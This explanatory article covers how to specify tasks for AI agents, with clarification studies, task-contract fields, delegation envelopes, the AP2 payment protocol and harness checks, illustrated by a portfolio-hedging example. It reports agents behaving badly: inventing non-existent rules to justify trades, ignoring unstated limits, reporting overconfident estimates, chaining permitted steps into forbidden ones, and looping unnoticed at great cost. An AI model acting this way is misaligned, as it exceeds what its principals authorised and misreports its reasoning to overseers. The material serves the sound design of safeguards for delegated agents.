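| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.0 | 51.1 | 56.1 | 74.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 71.4 | 72.9 |

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either one is low. Averaged over the five models, it was 0.68 in the household, compared with 0.39 for agents that gave a single confidence score, and 0.46 in the shop, compared with 0.18. The improvement is large, but an agent that asked at random would have a precision of about 50%, and two of the five models fell well below that in the shop. Perhaps a complete shopping request still leaves something open, and the test therefore penalises some sensible questions.

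The extra instructions may also distract the agent. When Matsnev's agent failed a task that the single-score agent solved, it had often debated at length whether the request was complete and given little thought to the action. Across five test sets, the average success rate fell from 28.6% with a single score to 27.0% with two. A difference that small could be due to chance, but some individual drops were much larger. GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2% on a set of realistic websites, and DeepSeek's fell from 54.0% to 22.9% on household tasks.

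For the asking rule, the agents' overconfidence matters most. The agents' confidence in their actions exceeded their success rate with every method that Matsnev tested. Suppose an agent is equally overconfident about its reading of an instruction, and reports a 3% chance of error when the true chance is 30%. With 500 dollars at stake, it would calculate an expected loss of 15 dollars and skip a question that costs 20 dollars, although the true expected loss is 150 dollars. An agent's estimate needs correcting against its track record before anyone uses it to calculate an expected loss.

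A fixed threshold also ignores the stakes. If asking a question costs $20, then under the rule the agent should ask when the chance of error is above 4% if a mistake would cost $500, but only when it is above 50% if a mistake would cost $40. Matsnev tried thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and found that no single one was best for every model and task.

Matsnev concludes that developers should train models to recognise vague requests instead of relying on prompts. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues track what is unknown about each argument of a tool, which suits tasks like filling in an order form. According to Matsnev, the team's training raised a small model's accuracy at clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a similar training method that rewards a model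 for asking questions that narrow down the user's goal.

#### A separate agent that looks for gaps

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) use a second agent to monitor the history of the work for missing information while the main agent explores and edits the code. They tested this on software problems with details removed, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness. The pair solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

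*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about the study, reports that the agent solved 54.8% of the problems without asking questions and 70.4% when given complete descriptions. The pair solved 69.4%, recovering nearly all of the loss. It asked questions on 68.8% of the problems, averaging 3.06 on each of those, or roughly 14 questions for each additional problem solved. If each question cost 20 dollars, an additional solution would cost about 290 dollars, which is cheap for some software faults and far too much for others. Another model, Kimi K2.6, also reached 69.4% but asked questions on 87% of the problems and averaged 8.71 questions.

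The article also reports that the pair asked most of its questions in the early and middle parts of the work, while the single agent asked 43.9% of its questions in the late part. Although a programmer can undo an hour of misguided edits, a trading agent that asks late may already hold the wrong position.

An outside test of the two-agent method was less favourable. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the method with four other models on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, and compared the agents' questions with a reference list of necessary questions. The average F1 was 27.3%, barely above the 25.3% of a plain prompt that let the model ask. The second agent found a few more of the necessary questions but also asked more unnecessary ones. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, which counted solved problems in large codebases rather than matching questions about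 short programs, but it is a reason not to expect the same gain everywhere.

Fang and colleagues tested their own method, which scored 41.2%. Their system directly checks whether the answer to a candidate question would change what the agent does. For each question, it writes two plausible answers, generates three programs for each answer, and runs all six programs on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups give different results on some input, where a result counts if at least two of a group's three programs agree on it.

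Removing this check in a test with GPT-5-mini lowered precision from 36.2% to 28.0% and raised recall from 34.6% to 38.9%. The check therefore blocks many useless questions and a few useful ones. Even with the full method, the agents failed to ask 62% of the necessary questions on average.

A trading simulator would allow the same test. The harness could run the agent once with the answer "yes, you may use futures" and once with "no", and drop the question if both runs end in the same position. It should repeat the test in several market situations, since the answer may matter only after prices fall.

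### Too many questions

Some benchmarks penalise unnecessary questions. *HiL-Bench*, which tests agents on programming and database tasks with missing information, gives the example of an agent that needs five facts and finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its F1 score is only 14.5%. The agent would still fail the task, which requires all five facts. Extra questions also bring diminishing returns. In LHAW, agents asked more than twice as many questions for about one and a half times the gain.

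Useless questions also use up attention that the owner needs for useful ones. Suppose an agent meets 100 open points in a month. Guessing would cost an average of 150 dollars at five of them and one dollar at each of the others. If the agent asks only about the five, the owner spends 20 dollars' worth of attention on each and prevents 90% of the loss from them. That saves 675 dollars for 100 dollars of attention. If the agent asks about all 100, the owner may start clicking "yes" after a glance, spending one dollar's worth of attention on each and preventing only 10% of the total loss. That saves 84.50 dollars for the same 100 dollars of attention, which leaves the owner 15.50 dollars worse off than if the agent had never asked.

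These figures are illustrative, and the result depends mainly on how fast the owner's attention fades. Owners can test their attention by having someone occasionally add obviously wrong orders to the simulator's requests, then counting how many they approve.

How the agent asks also matters. Instead of "Place this order?", it could write: "Puts cost 200,000 dollars now and limit your loss to 700,000. Futures on half the portfolio cost nothing now, but you lose 500,000 if the market falls 10% and give up half of any gain. Which do you want?" The owner can still pick the first option out of habit, but will at least have seen the alternative. If the owner picks futures three times in a row, that preference belongs in the instruction so that the agent no longer needs to ask.

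## Writing the task contract

A task contract records the points the principal has decided to specify, in a form that someone else can check. It may be half a page of ordinary sentences. Working through named fields helps expose gaps that a fluent instruction can hide, because an empty field is easy to see.

The nine fields in this table cover the kinds of gap described earlier and issues that arise while the agent works. The entries come from the invented portfolio, and their figures are illustrative.

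| Field | Weak entry | Better entry | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and measure | "Protect the portfolio" | Halve the loss from a general market fall, measured by market exposure at the close | Which kind of loss matters |
| Trigger | "If needed" | The portfolio closes more than 5% below its highest close of the past 60 trading days | When to act |
| Permitted means | "Suitable instruments" | Short one named index future and use nothing else | Puts, sales, borrowing |
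| Amount and time | "A sensible hedge, promptly" | Exposure between 0.45 and 0.55 by the next close | How much, how soon |
| Admissible data | "Current prices" | Official closing prices from one named feed, dated the last trading day | Which figures count |
| Authority | "Use your judgement" | The agent may trade while total margin stays below 600,000 dollars; the owner approves anything above | Who decides |
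| Unclear field | "Ask if unsure" | Reload stale prices once, then ask; without a reply an hour before the close, place no order | What to do in doubt |
| Stopping rule | None | The permission ends on 31 December or when the owner withdraws it | How long the instruction lasts |
| Record | "Keep me informed" | Log the prices used, the exposure before and after, and the source of each value in the order | What the agent assumed |

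The objective is useful even when the other fields already fix the action. It guides the agent in situations those fields don't cover and helps the owner judge afterwards whether the hedge was any use. Writing it next to the other fields also exposes contradictions. *Specificity Guide* recommends telling an agent to sell monthly call options on the customer's Apple shares at a delta of 0.25, with a target of $2,500 a month. (A call option gives its buyer the right to buy the shares at a set price.) The delta determines which options the agent sells and the customer's holding limits how many, so the income depends on the market. If the options bring in only $1,600, the agent must either miss the target or break the delta rule. The principal should decide in advance which of the two takes priority.

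A task contract works best when it lists the means the agent may use. A ban on put options would still let the agent borrow, or buy a fund that rises when the market falls, and agents in AM-Bench usually acted as if unstated limits didn't exist. Permitting "this future and nothing else" also excludes instruments the owner has never heard of.

The task contract needs a separate field for authority because an agent can often do more with a tool than it has permission to do. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) points out that the same text may be acceptable as a draft but forbidden as a sent message.

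They also match the agent's response to what is missing. If the meaning is unclear, the agent should ask. If a source is out of date, it should fetch a newer one. If the method is doubtful, it should simulate the action or use an approved tool, and if it lacks permission, it should seek approval or not act. An owner would rather have the agent replace yesterday's prices with current ones than answer a question about them. The field for unclear points should also state what the agent does if nobody answers. Otherwise, an agent that asks at noon and gets no reply has to guess whether to trade just before the market closes.

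*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a failure that can occur without a stopping rule. In late 2025, two of a team's four research agents got stuck in a loop of asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the model calls cost $47,000.

The record should show which contract field each value in an order came from, since the order itself doesn't. If the agent has to write "no field" next to the expiry month of a future, the owner has found a gap in the contract.

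### "Hedge if needed", rewritten

The owner could replace the three words with this:

> I want to halve what I lose if the whole market falls. If the portfolio closes more than 5% below its highest close of the past 60 trading days, ignoring money I pay in or take out, short the named index future until market exposure is 0.50, give or take 0.05. Finish by the next close. Use no other instrument. If prices are still stale after one reload, or if total margin would exceed 600,000 dollars, ask me. If I haven't replied an hour before the close, place no order and tell me. Otherwise do nothing.

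Margin is the collateral a broker requires for futures. Market exposure is the value of the shares minus the value the futures cover, divided by the value of the shares. An unhedged portfolio has an exposure of 1, and shorting futures on half of the portfolio reduces its exposure to 0.50.

Suppose the portfolio is worth 10 million dollars when the agent places the hedge, and the market then falls another 10%. The shares lose 1,000,000 dollars. If the agent stopped at an exposure of 0.55, it has futures on 4.5 million dollars, which gain 450,000. If it stopped at 0.45, the futures gain 550,000. Every run that complies with the contract therefore loses between 450,000 and 550,000 dollars. These losses differ by at most 100,000 dollars, compared with 1,000,000 across the five readings of the original instruction.

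The calculation keeps the earlier simplifications, including a portfolio that moves one for one with the index. It also assumes that the futures contract tracks the index exactly and that every agent finishes trading before the index falls.

Some of the contract's wording prevents odd results. If the owner withdrew 600,000 dollars from a 10 million dollar portfolio at its peak, the portfolio would close 6% below its high and trigger a hedge, unless the contract excluded withdrawals. The definition of exposure matters too. After a further fall of 20%, the shares are worth 8 million dollars and the futures cover 4 million, so the exposure is still 0.50. If the agent instead divided by the value of the whole account, which includes a gain of 1 million on the futures, it would get 4/9, or 0.44, and would have to buy some futures back.

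The contract also sets a target level instead of an amount to trade. If the portfolio stays 5% below its high for three weeks, the agent hedges once and does not hedge again, because it has already reached 0.50. The prompt from *Specificity Guide* set no target level, so it could lead to fifteen purchases of put options.

The tolerance has to suit the size of the futures contracts. If one future covers $250,000, an agent can short 18 to 22 of them and stay within the limits. An owner with a $200,000 portfolio couldn't use the same text, because a single future would cover more than the whole portfolio. No available action would satisfy the instruction, so the task would fail the first condition for being well-posed.

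#### What is still open

The owner has left at least three points to the agent:

- when during the day to trade, and whether to split the order;
- what to do when the future expires;
- when to remove the hedge.

The timing of trades within the day can matter more than the tolerance. Suppose the market falls 3% during the trading day after the trigger. An agent that shorted half at the open loses $150,000 that day, and one that waited until just before the close loses $300,000, though both complied. An owner who cares about this difference could ask for equal orders every hour.

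The agent needs a separate threshold for removing the hedge. If it drops the hedge as soon as the portfolio is less than 5% below its high, small movements around that level can make it trade back and forth. A hedge placed at 5.2% below the high and removed at 4.8% loses about 21,000 dollars on 5 million dollars of futures, before trading costs, and ten such rounds lose 210,000. A template in *Specificity Guide* for oversized positions avoids this problem by having the agent act when a holding exceeds 10% of the portfolio and trim it to 8%. The owner could likewise have the agent hedge at 5% below the high and remove the hedge at 2%.

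#### A narrow result can be a bad one

If the market recovers right after the agent hedges and the portfolio returns to its old high, the shares gain about $526,000 and the futures lose between $237,000 and $289,000. The compliant runs then end within $53,000 of each other, and all of them would have done better without a hedge.

The hedge can also fail to cover the owner's main risk. If the owner mostly holds airline shares, and these fall 10% while the index stays level, the futures gain nothing. Every run that follows the contract loses 1,000,000 dollars, so the spread is zero, but only because all the agents carried out the same unsuitable plan. The contract has moved the choice of hedge from the agent to the owner, who may choose badly.

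### "Act fairly", rewritten

The executor with 200 to divide among claims of 100, 200 and 300 has to name one rule. Proportional division is a common choice:

> Pay each creditor the same fraction of their admitted claim. Round every payment down to the cent. Hand out the leftover cents one at a time, starting with the creditor who lost the most to rounding, and break ties in favor of the earlier filing date. Pay nobody before claims close on 30 June. If anyone contests a claim, or the law gives a claim priority, pay nobody and refer the matter to me.

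The payments are 33.33, 66.67 and 100.00. Ordinary rounding would give the same figures here, but in other cases it can pay out more than the estate contains. For example, three equal claims on an estate of 200 would each receive 66.67, for a total of 200.01.

The closing date and the route for disputes protect creditors from mistakes that the executor would find hard to reverse. Suppose the agent pays at once, and the largest creditor then proves that she is owed 500 instead of 300. Claims now total 800 and the correct payments are 25, 50 and 125, so the agent has overpaid the other two creditors by a total of 25 and would have to ask for it back. An executor who wants to pay sooner could tell the agent to use the highest amount anyone claims, pay the uncontested creditors 25 and 50, and hold the rest until the dispute ends. If the claim stays at 300, the agent then pays those two creditors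 another 8.33 and 16.67.

The text does not show that proportional division is fair. The largest creditor may object because she would receive 150 under the equal-losses rule. But she can now see which rule the executor chose, check the arithmetic and direct her objection to someone who can answer it.

### Four contracts and a delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb, who published their proposal in April 2026, group the fields into four contracts. The semantic contract settles what the request means, the evidentiary contract which sources count, the procedural contract which methods the agent may use, and the institutional contract what it has authority to do. Their example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." A simple agent would start looking for flights. In their scheme the request first becomes four sets of terms:

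- Meaning: the traveller must arrive before the meeting starts, in the same cabin unless someone approves a change. If the meeting time is missing, the agent asks.
- Evidence: the agent uses the current booking, the current travel policy, the approved employee profile, and airline availability less than 15 minutes old.
- Method: it retrieves the booking, checks the policy, searches for alternatives and places a temporary hold on a fare. If it needs approval and can't get it, it releases the hold.
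- Authority: it acts alone only for domestic trips in the same cabin that cost at most 200 more than the original. Foreign travel, visa risks and larger differences go to a person.

The delegation envelope is the set of actions that pass all four tests. If *A* is the set of available actions, and σ, ε, π and ι are the tests for meaning, evidence, method and authority, then

*D* = {*a* ∈ *A* : σ(*a*) and ε(*a*) and π(*a*) and ι(*a*)}.

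In the travel case, the agent may hold a fare and draft a message to the traveller. It asks about a price close to the cap, and it may not buy a ticket or change a foreign itinerary without approval. Even this careful example doesn't specify a currency for the cap of 200.

An agent often can't be certain that an action passes. It may have inferred the meeting time from an e-mail, for instance. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a version with probabilities, in which the agent may act if

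Pr[σ(*a*) and ε(*a*) and π(*a*) and ι(*a*)] ≥ α(*R*(*a*)).

*R*(*a*) is a score for how severe the action's consequences could be, and the threshold α never falls as that score rises. If the agent is 97% sure that the action passes each of the four tests, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all four is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. With illustrative thresholds of 80% for a fare hold and 95% for a purchase, the agent could place the hold but would have to ask before buying. To buy without asking, it would need to be nearly 99% sure that the purchase passes each test.

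This works only if the probabilities are sound, but the agents in Matsnev's tests were overconfident. An agent that wrongly reports 99% for each test arrives at 96% and buys the ticket. For large sums, a fixed dollar limit is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate.

Armesto and Kolb also prove that if every new test in an edited contract is at least as strict as the one it replaces, the new envelope contains no action that the old one excluded. An owner who lowers the margin limit therefore doesn't have to reread the other fields. The result fails if the owner also gives the agent a new tool or role, because it may allow actions that nobody considered when writing the original tests.

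They also propose a measure for the third condition of a well-posed task, that the envelope survives rewording. The measure divides the number of actions that only one of two versions permits by the number that at least one permits, averages this over many rewordings, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the original hedge contract permits 18 to 22 futures and a reworded version permits 20 to 24. Four of the seven sizes appear in only one version, so the stability for this pair is 1 − 4/7, or 0.43.

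The paper reports no new experiments. It hypothesises that contracts reduce unauthorised actions, and do so more efficiently than giving the model more reasoning time, and it includes a plan for testing both claims. Both authors are executives of a company that develops agent systems. They acknowledge that writing and reviewing contracts can take so much work that a system becomes unusable.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden action

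An agent can stay inside its envelope at every step and still do something its principal would have forbidden. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an organisation lets an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not both for the same payment. The rule exists so that no one can steal money alone. Checking each action separately would let an agent draft a payment and then approve it.

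They therefore add a test *G* for the whole sequence. A sequence (*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) is inside the envelope only if every step is permitted and the sequence passes *G*. *G* can cover the order of steps, the total risk and who approved what. It can't be computed from the latest action alone, so someone has to keep a record of the earlier ones.

Limits on amounts often need to cover the total as well as each action. If the travel agent may accept a fare difference of 200 and the meeting moves twice, it could spend an extra 190 each time, or 380 in all. A portfolio owner who limits each order to 1 million dollars of futures hasn't prevented the agent from placing ten such orders. The hedge contract avoids this by limiting total margin.

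A similar problem can arise when two agents work at the same time. Suppose both notice that the portfolio has closed 6% below its high. Each reads an exposure of 1.00, shorts 5 million dollars of futures and believes it has cut exposure to 0.50. Either order alone would have been correct, but together they hedge the entire portfolio. The contract could prevent this by authorizing only one agent to trade, or by requiring agents to include pending orders when they calculate exposure.

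Ye and Tan solve the corresponding problem for budgets with a conservation rule. When an agent passes parts of a job to other agents, the budgets it gives them may not add up to more than its own. They apply the rule to resources such as tokens and calls to outside services, but an owner could also apply it to futures. If the whole task permits a short position of 5 million dollars, the agent could give two helpers limits of 3 million and 2 million.

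### Contracts for budgets and for chains of agents

Ye and Tan's January 2026 proposal mainly governs how much an agent may consume and for how long. A contract has seven parts: the inputs, the required outputs, the skills the agent may use, the resource limits, the duration, the success criteria and the conditions that end the contract. It starts as a draft, becomes active and ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated from outside.

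Each success criterion has a weight, and the agent fulfills the contract when the weights of the criteria it meets add up to at least a set threshold. This works well for a report that should be accurate, complete and readable, but badly for prohibitions. Suppose the owner gives a weight of 0.5 to the right size of hedge, 0.3 to the right instrument and 0.2 to meeting the deadline, with a threshold of 0.7. An agent that uses the wrong instrument but meets the other two criteria scores 0.7 and fulfills the contract. A ban belongs in the list of permitted skills, where good results elsewhere can't outweigh it.

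The formal notation doesn't remove every gap either. Ye and Tan require consumption not to exceed the budget, but they also treat a contract as violated once consumption reaches the budget. An agent that is allowed 50 calls and makes exactly 50 therefore both satisfies and violates the contract. Anyone who writes "up to" or "at most" in a contract should check that its terms agree on whether the limit itself is allowed.

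Ye and Tan tested their system with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, which are now old models. In the largest experiment, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it, on 70 programming problems. The pair had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds with a contract, and no token limit and up to six rounds without one. With the contract, average use fell 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the pair solved 37 problems instead of 42.

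That difference in solved problems could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The saving is also hard to attribute, because the contract changed the token limit, the number of rounds and the prompt together. The average run used far less than 50,000 tokens, so the token limit can't have mattered often. The standard deviation without a contract was about 73,000 tokens, roughly twice the mean, which suggests that a few runaway jobs used much of the total.

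In another experiment, 50 research tasks passed through three agents, and the conservation rule held every time. One agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the system halted it, because the system can count a call's tokens only when the call ends. In a third experiment, agents solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles under an urgent contract and 86% under one that allowed more reasoning and more time. A tight limit can reduce quality, so the principal has to choose between a tight limit and better results.

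None of these experiments used a vague instruction, so they don't show that a contract helps an agent interpret "needed". They do support the claim that limits can contain runaway costs.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, February 2026) proposes a design for longer chains, in which agents hire other agents or people. Its most useful idea for a contract writer is "contract-first decomposition". Before delegating a task, the delegator asks how to verify the result. If verification would be too subjective, costly or complex, the delegator splits the task until each part has a workable check. "Hedge if needed" gives the delegator nothing to check, but "exposure between 0.45 and 0.55 at the close" can be checked with one division. The method can't guarantee that the easily checked parts add up to what the principal wanted, as the portfolio of airline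 shares shows.

Tomašev and colleagues also want stricter terms for irreversible actions, such as a financial trade. If a failure is reversible, the system may reassign the work automatically, but if it is irreversible and critical, the system should stop the task or bring in a person. An agent that delegates part of its work should grant only the permissions that part requires. In a long delegation chain, certain agents would have to either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal to renew their authority.

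To handle disputes, they suggest that the agent doing the work deposit money before it starts. The work counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a fixed period and deposits a matching sum. If the dispute can't be resolved automatically, a panel decides it. An executor could use this process against an agent that miscalculated the payments. It would help the creditors less, since they aren't parties to that contract, and they would still need the dispute process in the executor's own text.

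Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, predictable tasks with little at stake, negotiating and verifying a contract can take more effort than the task is worth. An agent told to rename a file, for example, doesn't need a contract with nine fields.

### What a buyer signs

Payment companies are turning some of these fields into signed documents that software can check. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), these documents are called mandates. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds. A Checkout Mandate, which goes to the merchant, covers what the agent may buy. A Payment Mandate, which goes to the companies handling the payment, covers how much the agent may pay, to whom, and with which card or account. Either kind can be open, with conditions for a future purchase, or closed, with one final cart and price.

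When the buyer won't be present, the process works like this:

1. The shopping agent drafts open mandates with the buyer's conditions.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, shows them to the buyer, who approves and signs, for example with a fingerprint.
3. Later, the agent fills a cart. The merchant signs the cart, and the agent signs closed mandates for it.
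4. The merchant checks the cart against the buyer's conditions, and the payment companies check the amount and the payee.
5. Both sides issue signed receipts.

An open mandate can list acceptable items. In the documentation's example, a buyer wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with the socks and either pair of shoes passes, but a cart with both pairs of shoes fails. The buyer has written out the set *H* of actions that satisfy the instruction and has confirmed that any of them is acceptable.

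Preferences that don't fit a standard field are harder to specify. In the documentation's example, a buyer wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit fits a standard field, although the buyer still has to decide whether it includes fees. No standard field covers "near the main stage", so the agent would have to turn it into a list of seats. If the merchant can't tell whether it can meet the conditions, it can return an "unresolved constraint" error, which brings the buyer back to approve the final cart.

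AP2 can also limit a series of payments. A buyer can permit up to twelve monthly payments within a total budget. Before each payment, the software adds the new amount to everything spent so far and refuses the payment if the total exceeds the budget.

The documentation is itself ambiguous about the units of a payment limit. It defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but the short example beside that definition gives 100.50. A longer example uses 20000 for a purchase of 199 dollars, which fits the definition. A programmer who follows the definition would read 100.50 as about one dollar. One who follows the short example might write 200 for a limit of 200 dollars, which would block almost every purchase if the system reads the number as cents. Writing the limit in cents for a system that expects dollars would raise it a hundredfold.

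The mandate fixes one interpretation of the user's request, but the agent still has to produce that interpretation. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants. In an example from *Agents of Commerce*, an article on an earlier version, a buyer asks for a certain model of running shoes as soon as they go on sale, and the agent asks for the maximum price, the size and the colour. Those questions fill the obvious gaps in the request. But if the agent lists the wrong model and the buyer signs after only a quick look, the mandate becomes good evidence that the buyer agreed to that model.

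### Which fields the proposals cover

The schemes overlap a good deal, though they come from different problems. This table sets three of them against the nine fields.

| Field | Armesto and Kolb | Ye and Tan | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Acceptance criteria | Required outputs, weighted criteria | Acceptable items |
| Trigger | The request itself | Start time | Range of payment dates |
| Permitted means | Approved tools and workflow | Listed skills | Permitted merchants and payment methods |
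| Amount and time | Caps in the authority contract | Resource budget, duration | Price range, total budget, expiry |
| Admissible data | Approved sources, maximum age | Rules for valid inputs | Cart signed by the merchant |
| Authority | Roles and approvals | Human approval left to future work | Buyer's signature |
| Unclear field | Ask, fetch, simulate or seek approval | None | Error that recalls the buyer |
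| Stopping rule | Stop conditions | Termination conditions | Expiry, maximum number of payments |
| Record | Logs kept for a set period | Final state, for audit | Signed receipts |

None of the three has a built-in field for a condition such as "5% below the 60-day high", so an owner who adapts one for a standing instruction has to add the trigger. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of condition if they also supply the procedure for checking them.

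AP2 is further along than the research proposals in that developers can download and run working samples. The samples demonstrate the exchange of signatures but don't measure how often a signed mandate matches what the buyer had in mind.

Mastercard's related framework, Verifiable Intent, lets users authorise agents to act within defined boundaries and keeps a verifiable record of what those users intended, according to National Technology News' *Google backs development of open standards for agentic payments*. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, writes that Mastercard developed it with Google and that both frameworks are now part of the alliance's work. FIDO is an industry association that sets open standards and promotes passkeys as a replacement for passwords.

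PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that on 28 April 2026 the alliance announced two working groups, one on how users delegate actions to agents and one on payments. The payments group will draw on the frameworks that Google and Mastercard contributed. Google released version 0.2 of AP2 the same day, with support for purchases made when the buyer is not present. In August 2026, AP2's documentation said standardisation was still continuing in those groups, so a company that builds on the current fields should expect some of them to change.

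## Testing and enforcing the contract

A model can misread a task contract in a prompt, just as it can misread any other instruction. The limits in a payment mandate are firmer because ordinary software checks them before a payment goes through. The portfolio's owner can get similar protection for part of the hedge contract if the harness checks each order the model writes before it reaches the broker.

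### What software can check

Software can check a field when it can work out the answer from the order and from records that the agent can't edit. These are checks for the hedge contract:

| Field | Check before the order goes out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | The order is for the one named future | The owner named an unsuitable future |
| Amount | Exposure after this order and all pending ones is between 0.45 and 0.55 | The owner wanted a smaller hedge |
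| Counterparty | The order goes to the owner's broker and account | Someone entered the wrong account in the records |
| Age of data | The prices carry the last trading day's date | The prices are recent but incorrect |
| Authority | Total margin does not exceed 600,000 dollars, or the owner has approved this order | The owner approved it without reading it |

With a $10 million portfolio and futures that cover $250,000 each, an order for 22 futures leaves an exposure of 0.45 and passes. An order for 23 leaves 0.425, so the harness rejects it, whatever reason the model gives.

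No such calculation can show whether an agent acted fairly, prudently or in good faith. Sometimes the principal can replace part of the standard with something measurable. The executor did this by choosing proportional division, and a buyer could turn part of "deal in good faith" into "pay within ten days of accepting the goods". For the rest, someone has to review the action before it takes effect, using written examples of what the principal would accept and refuse. A second model can do some of the reviewing, but it may default to the same interpretation as the first, so the principal should test it on cases they have already decided. If review would take too long, a low spending limit can at least reduce the loss from a bad judgement.

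### A market with 3,505 real accounts

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that combined hard checks with softer instructions. For 21 days, 3,505 agents traded their users' ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, against 12 speculative tokens. Users could configure and pause their agents but couldn't choose ordinary trades. Every trade cost 2.3% in fees, and total volume reached about $20 million. The researchers belong to DXRG, the group behind the market, so they were assessing their own system.

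A user's wishes became a transaction in six steps:

1. The user set five sliders from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding period and diversification, and could add written strategies with a priority and an expiry date. The system stored these settings on the blockchain.
2. Before each decision, the harness combined the settings with market data, the account's holdings and the agent's recent actions in one prompt.
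3. The model, Qwen3-235B for every agent, had to reply with exactly one tool call: buy, sell or observe, which meant doing nothing.
4. Software checked the token, the balance, the size of the trade and the acceptable change in price, and rejected any call that failed.
5. A program on the blockchain that held the user's money carried out the trade. The agent could swap tokens through it but couldn't withdraw money or change the settings.
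6. The system logged the prompt, the model's reasoning, the tool call, the result of the checks and the outcome together.

The trade-size slider only influenced the model's choice, while a separate maximum trade size was a hard limit that no written strategy could override. Of the trades that passed the checks, 99.9% settled. This figure leaves out rejected calls and doesn't measure whether users wanted the trades.

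Before launch, the team revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. They replayed 3,000 saved situations and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning. They found five main failures.

| Failure | What the agents did | What the team changed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rules | Justified sales with rules that didn't exist, such as "Rule A" | Removed law-like wording, banned invented thresholds, and told agents that past decisions set no precedent | From 57% to 3% of sales |
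| Fixation on fees | Did nothing because they read about the fee before the market data | Put the fee next to typical daily price moves of 10% to 50% | From 32.5% to under 10% of observations |
| Misread payout | Sold a crashing token although its holders were due compensation | Explained the compensation before the crash | Capital in use rose from 42.9% to 78.0% |
| Soft numbers read as rules | Treated rough guidance as targets | Replaced the numbers with comparisons | Activity slider worked in the right order again |
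| Trading to a rhythm | Treated the time since the last trade as a signal | Banned fixed rhythms and filtered the agents' memory | Fewer cases in samples, with no figure given |

The fourth failure matters most for contracts with many numbers. To pace the agents, the team had given them a minimum rate of doing nothing for each level of the activity slider. Agents at level 5, the most active setting, then traded on only 8.3% of their turns, compared with 10.7% at level 3 and 12.9% at level 4. Some agents also read "allocate up to 33%" as a target and kept rebalancing towards it. An agent with the hedge contract might likewise treat the 600,000 dollar margin limit as an amount to use. It helps to label every number as a target, a limit or an example, and to leave out numbers meant only as a rough guide.

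The position of a sentence also mattered. When the team moved the sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, the share of reasoning samples that cited it rose from 3% to 74%, with the same wording, model and market.

The drop in invented rules is less certain than it looks because it is based on what the agents wrote. An agent told not to cite such rules may stop mentioning them but still sell for the same reasons. The agents did change their behaviour by using more capital, though this did not necessarily benefit the users.

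The team then froze the prompt for the live market. Agents at the lowest activity setting traded on 2.8% of their turns and those at the highest on 16.8%. The trade-size slider moved the typical purchase from about 2% of available ETH to about 95%. Users who gave exit conditions or changed specific settings ended in profit 4.2 times as often as users who asked their agent to outperform or pick winners. But this comparison was not randomized, and people who write precise instructions may also choose better strategies.

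Checking each account separately didn't prevent crowding. On the third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour without communicating, and each purchase could comply with its user's limits.

### Information and permission

An order can be within every numerical limit and still lack permission. An agent might read a broker's note that recommends futures, see that the broker has reserved the margin, and find last week's approval of a similar trade, but none of these authorises today's order. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a system, SAGE-Fin, that separates such information from permission to act.

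SAGE-Fin requires a receipt for each action that ties permission to one exact order, account, limit and period. Receipts have types, so a record that margin has been set aside can't serve as permission to trade, and permission to trade can't serve as permission to change a policy. The system checks the receipt again just before the action, so if an owner approves an order at eleven o'clock and its price data is stale by three, the approval no longer works.

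SAGE-Fin records missing or stale requirements as "coverage debt". The researchers give the example of the instruction "block strategies when drawdown exceeds five percent", where a drawdown is a fall from an earlier peak. The instruction doesn't specify the period over which to measure the fall, the source of the figure, what to do if that source is stale, or how to undo a false alarm. SAGE-Fin won't enforce the policy until someone settles these points and the policy has passed its tests and been approved.

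The most an agent may do is

*A* = *A*_base ∧ *A*_coverage ∧ *A*_state ∧ *A*_regime,

where ∧ selects the most restrictive of the limits. They come from the type of action, the missing requirements, the state of the account and, where relevant, market conditions. For trades, the levels run from "blocked" through analysis and simulated trading to small live trades. If three limits allow a live trade and the fourth allows only analysis, the agent may only analyse. A strong market signal therefore can't compensate for a missing approval, as it could if the system added up weighted scores.

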